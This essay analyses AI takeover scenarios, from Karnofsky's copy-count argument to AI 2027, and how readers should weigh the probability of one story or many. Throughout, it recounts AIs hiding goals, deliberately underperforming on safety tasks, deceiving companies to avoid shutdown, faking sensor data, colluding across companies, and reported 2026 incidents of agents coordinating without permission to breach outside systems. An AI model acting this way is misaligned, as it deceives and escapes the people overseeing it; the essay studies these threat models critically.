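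Readers may wonder whether to trust a conclusion less when an author drops the new technology but keeps the conclusion. One commenter on titotal's essay imagined a passenger, Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter wrote that she could still be right, but that her listeners should lower their confidence somewhat. Another commenter objected that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one example of it. A further reply was that if ten of the clearest ways to sink the ship all proved impossible, the danger would surely look smaller, so ruling out one of them should make it look at least slightly smaller.

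The last reply is right, but the failure counts more for a reader whose belief rested more on the failed route. Suppose a reader gives molecular machines a 10% chance of working for the AI and ordinary means a 5% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one would work is 14.5%, which falls to 5% if the machines turn out to be impossible. A reader who never believed in the machines would stay at 5%. The new version of the story may therefore be easier to believe than the old one, even though the discovery that prompted it made takeover less likely.

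### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity by ordinary means. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He first summarised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older argument, in which an AI with "cognitive superpowers" out-plans everyone and invents overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky expected many readers to find that convincing, but he didn't think the danger depended on it. He instead assumed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and not much more.

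His argument relies on an AI costing far more to train than to run. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing such systems might need. In his example, training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run the finished AI for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

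Whoever trained the AI could use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this was more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US military, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so their number might soon reach billions.

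The result is a ratio, so an error in either figure changes it in proportion. If the training run stayed the same but each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival, around 2036, and wrote that the report's central estimates would give even more copies at a later date. A developer that had spent its whole budget on training might be unable to pay for the same computing again. Karnofsky thought it would probably find the money, since investors who had backed a speculative project would have more reason to pay once it worked.

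Karnofsky accepted that people's ability to switch off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, which would need somewhere safe to operate. Human allies might own property on their behalf, for example, or the AIs might deceive a company about what its servers were doing. He presented these as speculative examples and said his main worry was the size of the AI population, not any particular way of avoiding shutdown. To make that worry easier to picture, he asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

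This version doesn't rely on superhuman intelligence or unknown physics, but it does need AIs that are cheap enough to run in enormous numbers, that cooperate, and that mostly behave well until they are ready. Karnofsky assumed the cooperation without arguing for it. He supposed that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and asked what would happen next. In the small story, only one AI has to make the attempt. A reader who thinks that has a probability of 0.3 should assign a lower probability to nearly every AI in the world making the attempt.

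Karnofsky also considered a world in which people run only a few human-level AIs. One of them might break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruit a few people and grow from there, with little competition for computing power. This scenario doesn't require a worldwide conspiracy at the start, but a small group has to grow enormously before anyone stops it.

Karnofsky, who had since joined the AI company Anthropic, returned to the question in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be in getting AIs at different companies to coordinate. He still thought people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

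A count of AI copies is easier to check than a story, but it gives readers less to picture. In *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reader who was grateful for a clear case aimed at sceptics said they could accept a point intellectually while other parts of their mind were frightened or had serious objections.

### Two stories built from familiar parts

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, turned this kind of argument into a story with characters and dates in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). A fictional company trains an AI that hides its real goals, gains control of the company's computers and spreads beyond them. The AI then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases. Only a small part of humanity survives, under the AI's control. Readers already know about hacking, war and epidemics, so Clymer doesn't have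 to explain new physics before starting the plot.

The AI in Clymer's story is less ordinary than the means it uses. It improves at tremendous speed and soon far surpasses its makers, so a reader who doubts that AI can advance that fast will still reject the story early on. The story also depends on diseases that do far more damage than any natural epidemic has done. Clymer wrote that the story was not a prediction and that he didn't expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control. He called it his worst nightmare, but also thought it disturbingly plausible.

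AI in Context's video version of the Sable story is a more direct example of revising a story for credibility. Its makers listed eight changes. They made six at least partly to bring Sable closer to current AI, and seven at least partly to simplify the story, which had to fit into 40 minutes along with the book's main arguments.

In the book, Sable shapes its own training by repeating the thoughts it wants future versions to have, while in the video it retrains itself directly. The video's makers also reduced how much Sable thinks and left out its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Purely for simplicity, they dropped its human-like long-term memory and an episode in which it tampers with a smaller version of itself that Galvanic is preparing. Such cuts can also help credibility, since each removes a claim that might be false.

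Some of the replacements add new requirements. The video's separate copies of Sable have to cooperate, whereas the book's Sable is a single mind. Copies of one AI may cooperate easily, but the story still depends on it. An AI that retrains itself also needs access to its own inner settings, which the book's Sable could influence from outside. The video's makers insisted that they were not criticising the book's realism.

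They also collected evidence for parts of the plot. The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, has a section on how realistic the story is, with references on seven topics. These include AIs that resist being shut down, AIs that seem to notice when someone is testing them, and a training run that brought a large jump in ability. Most of the topics concern how an AI might become dangerous and why it might turn against its makers. One, on biological risk, is relevant to a later part of the plot, but none covers how an AI would keep control of the world.

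### Real incidents as precedents

In 2026, writers gained better precedents for the early steps of their scenarios. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

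Writers no longer have to ask readers to imagine hundreds of AI agents working together to get into outside systems without permission. The agents' cooperation gives some support to the premise that Karnofsky simply assumed. But the agents at Hugging Face came from one company and were taking the same test, so they could coordinate much more easily than rival companies' AIs could in a revolt.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the other steps. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is a much narrower goal than ruling the world. Breaking into someone else's computer is also easier than running a complete copy of a large AI there unnoticed. Even if a reader became certain that the AI in the small story could copy itself, earn money and hire people, the probability of the whole story would rise only from about 1.5% to 4.5%. The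 AI would still have to try to take power, gain a decisive advantage and keep control, and no incident has yet set a precedent for the last two.

People also noticed the attack on Hugging Face and responded to it. The attack ended on 13 July, the company disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In the Sable story, by contrast, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. Agents that tried harder to hide might have escaped detection for longer, but an author who cites the attack as a precedent should also cite the response.

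### Resistance, and what an ordinary story leaves out

Ordinary means give people more chances to resist. In *AGI Ruin*, everyone dies at the same moment, so nobody can organise a defence. An AI that has to recruit helpers, buy property and obtain weapons will need much longer, and police, banks and armies already have experience with human enemies who do these things. If the added resistance halved the probability that the AI in the small story keeps control, from 0.5 to 0.25, it would cancel the gain from making its decisive advantage more believable.

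A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 in existence. Disease was a plausible route, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to kill everyone, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

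The team concluded that human extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. The last requirement is especially hard to meet in a story that uses only ordinary means, because the AI depends on people to run the power stations and repair its machines.

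Takeover, however, is an easier goal than extinction. A plan to kill everyone fails if a few thousand people survive on remote islands, but those survivors couldn't stop an AI from controlling the rest of the world. An AI can also take control while leaving the engineers in their jobs. An author who gives up exotic technology therefore has good reason to claim only that the AI takes over.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs before an attack, but thought people might not stop it in time. He pointed out that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together. Humans could also mobilise quickly against the AIs, though, since nearly all of them would have a reason to join the defence.

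His 2025 interview contains a better answer. An AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest for years while people put it in charge of more and more. Once it wrote everyone's code and managed most of the economy, resistance would come too late. This requires the AI to be patient and people to keep handing over power, but it needs no hacking, no secret headquarters and, until the very end, no weapons. The story is hard to make vivid because for most of it nothing seems to go wrong.

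Stories that use only familiar means may also lead readers to underestimate a superintelligence. Someone who has read only about hacking and bribery may conclude that better passwords and stricter banks would make us safe. Karnofsky warned against relying on any single defence, such as shutting down servers, even against AIs no cleverer than people. A superintelligence might find a method that no author thought of or that one left out because it sounded absurd. A story that assumes as little as possible can show that there is a danger, but people who have to contain a superintelligence also need some idea of the most it could do.

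## Many short stories instead of one

Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing than the one about Sable. If an author describes four different ways for AI to take over, a reader who finds a flaw in one still has to deal with the other three. The author is claiming only that something like one of the stories will come true, not that any particular one will.

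Keeping the stories short also helps. A three-step sketch has fewer details that could be wrong than a full plot, and a reader may well finish ten sketches but not ten novels. But a sketch gives readers less to picture, so the author sacrifices some vividness in each story to make the set more credible.

### How the probabilities add up

The chance that at least one story in a set comes true is never lower than the chance of the likeliest story, and never higher than the sum of all their chances. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the stories overlap. If they are independent, meaning that the fate of one tells us nothing about the others, the simplest method is to work out the chance that every story fails and subtract it from 1:

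P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first story, p₂ is the probability of the second, and so on.

In the small story from the first section, an AI that tries to take power succeeds about 5% of the time. Suppose the author adds three more routes. The AI might steal money and buy weapons, persuade officials to hand over control, or set two countries against each other and take over while they fight. Each route would also work in 5% of attempts, independently of the others. All four fail with a probability of 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81.5%, so at least one works in about 18.5% of attempts. But the AI makes an attempt in only 30% of futures, so the overall chance of takeover by these routes is

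0.3 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 5.6%

Twenty routes at 5% each would raise the figure to about 19%. No number of routes can raise it above 30%, because in the other 70% of futures the AI never makes the attempt and every story fails. The attempt is a shared step, meaning an event that several stories need.

| Number of stories | Chance of at least one if the stories share nothing | Chance of at least one if all need the AI to make the attempt |
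|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 26% | 19% |
| 100 | 78% | just under 30% |

In the middle column, each story counts as an independent 1.5% chance. Ignoring the shared step hardly matters with four stories, but with a hundred it makes takeover look more than twice as likely as it should.

Stories often share more than one step. In the small story, the AI must also keep control after gaining a decisive advantage, and the probability that it does is 0.5. Keeping control may depend on something common to all the routes, such as whether an AI can run power stations without human help. If so, the total probability cannot exceed 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, however many stories are added.

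Variants therefore help only where they change a doubtful step. Suppose the author rewrites only the step in which the AI earns money, which already had a probability of 0.8. Even if the variants made that step certain, the probability of the whole story would rise only from about 1.5% to 1.9%. Four independent ways to gain a decisive advantage, each with the original 0.3 chance, would raise it to about 3.8%. A second, independent reason for an AI to seek power, also with a 0.3 chance, would raise the upper limit from 30% to 51%, which no further plan for victory could do.

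The calculation also assumes that the AI will find a route that works if there is one. An AI that can tell which routes will work, or try them one after another, has the full 18.5% chance. If it can't tell them apart and people shut it down after its first failure, it has only the 5% chance of the route it picks, however many stories the author has written.

Some writers argue that the shared steps are easier to reach than they look. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would soon outperform people, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* adds that an AI can be dangerous without human-style will, a single goal or a model of itself, as long as it steers towards some outcome.

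A looser definition makes a shared step more probable, but it may make the next step less probable. For example, the definition covers a system whose goal emerges from several AIs interacting while people carry information between them. An author who counts this as an AI with goals still has to show that such a system could hire strangers and seize power.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals their makers intend), published *What failure looks like* in 2019. It gives two short accounts of AI failure, because Christiano thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly defeats everyone was probably wrong.

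In one, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and those goals gradually diverge from what people want. Police forces lower the number of reported crimes by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking their money has affected the world. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

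In the other account, "going out with a bang", training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These AIs do well in training because doing so helps them gain influence. They remain useful until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes society vulnerable. Automated systems then fail one after another, and people can't recover.

The two accounts aren't independent, so a reader can't put their probabilities into the formula for independent routes. Christiano expected the problems to interact, and influence-seeking AIs could turn the slow decline into a sudden collapse. But the slow account doesn't require any AI to decide to seize power, so a reader who gives that decision only a 30% chance can't cap the probability of the whole set at 30%.

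Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". His broader worry was that if powerful training methods routinely produce influence-seeking AIs and people can't weed them out, things will probably go badly in one way or another.

### Two stories about an automated economy

In 2021, Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, each published a longer story about an economy that people no longer understand.

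*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, by Christiano, begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, give financial advice, design drones and build new AI systems. People can no longer evaluate the designs, so they judge the systems by results. The early mistakes are easy to fix. One AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalising any fraud discovered later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. Many find the situation frightening, but a country that stopped on its own would become militarily irrelevant.

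Eventually the systems that look for trouble become too complicated for anyone to check. The AIs have learned to make sure nobody ever reports a problem, and they find a way to do this without preventing the problems. They seize data centres, destroy sensors and replace the incoming data with images that show everything going perfectly. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Critch's story, the "Production Web", appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It starts with software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that they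 harm consumers.

By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

People in Christiano's story monitor the machines closely, and the machines try to make everything look good, so the disaster is sudden and leaves no trace in any report. The companies in Critch's story pursue production, so the danger becomes visible well before the end, but nobody can stop it. A reader who expects governments to shut down openly dangerous companies may reject Critch's story and still find Christiano's troubling. Someone who doubts that society would monitor AI so carefully may have the opposite reaction.

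But the stories depend on many of the same steps. In both, AI becomes good enough to run most of the economy, its goals differ from what people want, and competition keeps everyone from stopping. Christiano called the two stories similar in many ways. If the leading countries agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement, probably neither story would come true.

Christiano was unusually explicit about how far his story departed from his expectations. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. If the three were independent, a future at least that extreme on all of them would have a 0.1% to 0.8% chance. They are probably not independent, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but the story is clearly far from a forecast.

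He listed ways to change the story instead of writing every variant in full. An AI might have some unrelated goal and behave well only to gain power. It would then only need to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, without corrupting every sensor. The change from a slightly strange world to one transformed by AI might take three months, three years or thirty. He centred the story on about three years, which felt a bit fast to him, and thought a much slower version would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also suspected society would be less united than he had described, with AIs committing fraud everywhere and civilisation breaking down much earlier.

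Critch used variants more systematically. He told the Production Web story three times with the same ending and marked what he had changed. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers to digital currencies, and governments demand detailed reports until competition from countries with laxer rules forces them to give way.

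He wanted readers to notice that competitive pressure to produce drives all three versions. He calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue even if someone disrupts part of it and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who stops to look in a window hurries to catch up.

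The three versions are good evidence that the order of automation doesn't matter much, but not that competition would be strong enough to produce the ending, because every version assumes it would be. One critic asked why a company whose AI was aligned couldn't automate just as fully and compete just as well while serving its shareholders. If it could, competition would ruin humanity only if the companies' AIs were also misaligned.

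### What the best-known stories have in common

Later in 2021, two researchers compared seven takeover stories, including those by Christiano and Critch. They sorted the stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs come to have the wrong goals. A follow-up compared the human decisions each story requires, the strength of competition, the abilities the AIs need, and how well short-term fixes work.

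They found that fast and slow stories require readers to accept different things. In a story where one AI becomes superintelligent almost overnight, readers must accept an enormous jump in ability, but the writer doesn't have to explain why people let the danger grow for years. A slow story can work with a smaller jump in ability, but readers must believe that competition is strong enough to keep people using dangerous systems despite the warning signs.

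The best argument for telling both fast and slow stories is that they cover futures that can't both happen, so their risks add up. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a sudden jump and an 80% chance of gradual progress, and would give takeover a 10% chance in either case. A fast story alone covers only 2 percentage points of takeover risk, and a slow story covers another 8.

But the researchers also noted that all seven stories involve AIs that are highly capable across many subjects and can pursue long-term plans. Anyone who thinks companies won't build such AIs can reject all seven.

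Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, had taken the idea of alternative routes further in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). A disjunctive claim is true if any of several possibilities is true. Sotala listed alternatives for different parts of a story, such as how an AI becomes dangerous, how it escapes human control and whether there is one AI or many, instead of writing complete stories. He also argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe with a smaller advantage than it would need to defeat all of humanity.

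A few interchangeable parts can produce many stories. Five parts with three alternatives each would give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. These stories would not be independent, because each alternative appears in 81 of them. If one alternative turns out to be impossible, a third of the stories fail.

The research group AI Impacts took a less formal approach, collecting short future histories from many people. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aimed partly to check that abstract views, including predictions of extinction and proposals for safety, have at least one plausible concrete version. Participants wrote drafts, asked others what seemed unrealistic, and revised until the criticism subsided. The project had run two small workshops by October 2021. Kokotajlo's plan for one of them, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), gives "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of useful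 criticism.

That question can expose a step the author has skipped. But if the author answers it by explaining why the government did nothing, the story becomes more convincing without becoming more probable. By the conjunction rule, an added detail can never make a story more probable, and it usually makes it less so. Removing the doubtful event would be safer than explaining it.

The project had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of stories, so readers can't conclude anything from how many end badly. If nine out of ten stories end in disaster, the authors may have found disasters more interesting to write about.

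Writers with similar backgrounds may also leave out the same things. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on the views of leading scholars from several disciplines. It reports that the dominant stories alternate between threat and short-sighted faith in technical solutions, and that they come mainly from large technology companies, popular media and science fiction writers. A hundred stories by people with the same background may share an assumption that none of the writers has noticed, which would make the set much less varied than it looks.

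In July 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a broader set of scenarios in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He considered catastrophic misuse of AI, loss of control to misaligned AI, a small group of people seizing power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. A final category, which he called a "hot mess", covers futures in which many smaller failures add up and nobody can point to a single cause. He guessed that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

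Some of Barak's stories don't require an AI that seeks power, so they avoid the shared step in the small story. But they also support a different conclusion, because a dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in office is a disaster but not an AI takeover. An author can always make a set of stories more probable by widening what counts as the outcome, and should tell readers after doing so.

Barak considered several futures because a policy that prevents one disaster may encourage another. For example, restricting powerful AI to governments and a few trusted companies could reduce misuse, but it could also help a few people take control. A single vivid story about misuse would make the restriction look like an obvious improvement.

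He also questioned a step that many takeover stories share, in which an AI pretends to do its task while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. He argued that current AIs cheat and disobey, but that their failures are related to the task they were given, and that they don't generally pretend in this way. Within days, the attack on Hugging Face came to light. It partly fits his description, since the agents' main aim seems to have concerned the test they were taking. But hundreds of AIs also cooperated without permission, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AIs to monitor one another.

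### A list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) applied the same arithmetic to survival. He argued that survival, not catastrophe, needs a long series of unlikely events, in reply to people who kept telling him that catastrophe seemed to need one. Among other things, some organisation must have enough time to build AI safely, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%.

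If survival had twenty independent requirements, failing each one would be a different short story about how the world ends. Even with a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, humanity would meet all twenty only about 12% of the time. These figures are invented; Soares didn't give a probability for each requirement.

Soares expected the objection that his requirements aren't independent, and he agreed that a world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He wrote that no matter how many problems he listed, his estimate of the chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, then it has at least a 10% chance of surviving. He remained pessimistic because he thought the response to COVID-19 had shown how little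 competence to expect.

The essayist titotal pointed out in a comment that Soares's list depends on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat us. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that humans are bad at science compared with what is possible, and that an AI would probably have little trouble surpassing them. His reply supports the premise, but the argument still depends on it. If a misaligned AI had only a 60% chance of winning, the probability of ruin by this route couldn't exceed 60%, however many ways there were to end up with such an AI.

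### The British government's five futures

Government planners use sets of scenarios for a different purpose, to test whether a policy would still work if the future isn't what they expect. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers, built from six "critical uncertainties", or very important factors that nobody can predict well. These are how capable AI becomes, who develops and has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

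| Scenario | Progress in AI by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Adoption is limited, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models nearly catch up with the best private ones, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Humans stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
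| Take-Off | Accelerates | AIs with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems |

The method dates from an earlier set of scenarios, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published in 2025. That set had five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed those that were implausible or contradicted themselves, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they wanted a useful range of futures, they could choose an unlikely combination over a likelier but less interesting one.

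The office updated the set because AI had changed so much. It cited METR's estimate that the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time had grown from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Investment and use had also grown quickly, China had become the leader in openly available models, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. After comments from reviewers, the office separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also added Augmented Growth, a scenario with entirely new themes, to balance risks and opportunities better.

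*AI Scenarios 2030* gives no probabilities. The office considered them outside its scope and argued that calculation can't resolve uncertainty this deep. The five scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. Having five scenarios therefore doesn't give each a 20% chance, and adding another cheerful one wouldn't make a cheerful future more likely.

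In all five scenarios, even Slow Burn, AI becomes substantially more capable than it was in 2026, so none of them prepares policymakers for a complete halt in AI progress. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to wider use, although laws or public distrust could prevent this. It deliberately left out new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario.

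This caution makes the stories hard to criticize but also rather hard to picture. Take-Off describes AIs that accidentally acquired hidden goals during training and now work together, but its summary ends with a warning that they could cause severe harm and doesn't follow them through a takeover. The office encourages departments to write more specific stories for their own subjects, which would be more vivid but also more likely to be wrong.

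### How a list of stories affects its readers

A sound set of stories can still mislead its readers. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, describes how Stanford students estimated the causes of death in the United States. Some students judged how likely it was that a death had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and all other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73% although they cover the same deaths. This is an example of the unpacking effect from the first section.

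Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each. Listing the forms of A brings more evidence to mind and makes each form more noticeable, so s(A) rises even though the event is the same. Twenty stories about AI takeover could have this effect on a reader without containing any new evidence.

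The higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the students who saw the list came closer to the truth. But when the researchers separately listed unnatural causes such as accidents and murder, the average estimate for those also rose, from 32% to 53%, though the true figure is less than 10%. Unpacking raised both estimates, whether they had been too low or too high. A reader who has never thought about how an AI could take power may need such a list, but it may mislead one who already worries about little else.

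Experts have the same difficulty. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Exactly one of the possible outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities the experts assigned should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises they added up to more. Each scenario had made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough. Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many different ideas, were more susceptible than his "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea. The open-mindedness that usually helped foxes make better forecasts seems to have hurt them here.

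Other experiments found that imagining alternatives can improve judgement. People who explain why an outcome might happen tend to become too confident that it will. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome and others two. In all three studies, explaining a second outcome reduced this bias, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first. Explaining an alternative helped only if people found it plausible.

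These results are compatible because the experiments used different kinds of alternatives. Hirt and Markman's participants considered different outcomes, while the students who read a list of natural causes considered different forms of the same outcome. Twenty stories that all end in takeover resemble the list of causes, so they will probably raise a reader's estimate of how likely takeover is. A plausible story in which people keep control is more like Hirt and Markman's second outcome and may stop the reader from fixating on disaster. None of these experiments used AI scenarios, so the size of either effect on readers of such scenarios is a guess.

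Tetlock's results suggest that hopeful stories alone won't solve the problem, since a reader may raise the probability of every ending at once. Asking readers to make their probabilities add up to 100% would at least expose the error. They would also need to leave room for futures nobody has written about. In a 2021 survey, researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among different causes. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's slow decline, 16% to his sudden collapse and 26% to war or misuse. They gave the remaining quarter to "other", although some of the futures they then described were variations on the listed stories.

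## One story with two endings

In a set of separate stories, the reader has to learn new companies and new machines each time. A branching scenario avoids this by telling most of the story once, then giving it more than one ending. The part shared by all the endings is the trunk, and the event after which they separate is the branch point.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent AI scenario, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 until its AI becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and one in which people stay in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

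### From the first agents to the vote

By late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and concentrating on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026, a system called Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China brings its AI companies together around the country's leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. A month later, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any human. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. OpenBrain now makes a year's progress in algorithms every week.

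Agent-4 is misaligned. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It deliberately does poor work when safety research might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

OpenBrain catches Agent-4, but without conclusive proof. The model gets better at some safety tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. In October, someone leaks a memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind, and the story branches on its vote.

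### The race and the slowdown

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick changes and the warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. It designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 persuades the committee to give it more freedom, and within months most senior officials trust its advice.

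Agent-5 then reaches a secret understanding with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Each convinces its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let AI run new factories and much of their armed forces. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a single new AI replaces them both. People believe it will serve both countries, but it has inherited the goals of the AIs that designed it. For a while, most diseases can be cured and everyone has a generous income. In mid-2030, the new AI finds that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons.

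In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with Safer-1, which thinks in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research by only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without people noticing. By January 2028, the researchers have used what they learned from it to build Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

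Meanwhile, the President makes OpenBrain's five leading American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which helps it regain its lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028. According to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, superintelligent AIs then negotiate a new world order on behalf of their countries, power gathers around the people who own or control the AI, and most people receive a basic income for very little work.

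The slowdown is short. In the race ending, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, only four months earlier.

### How the authors arrived at two endings

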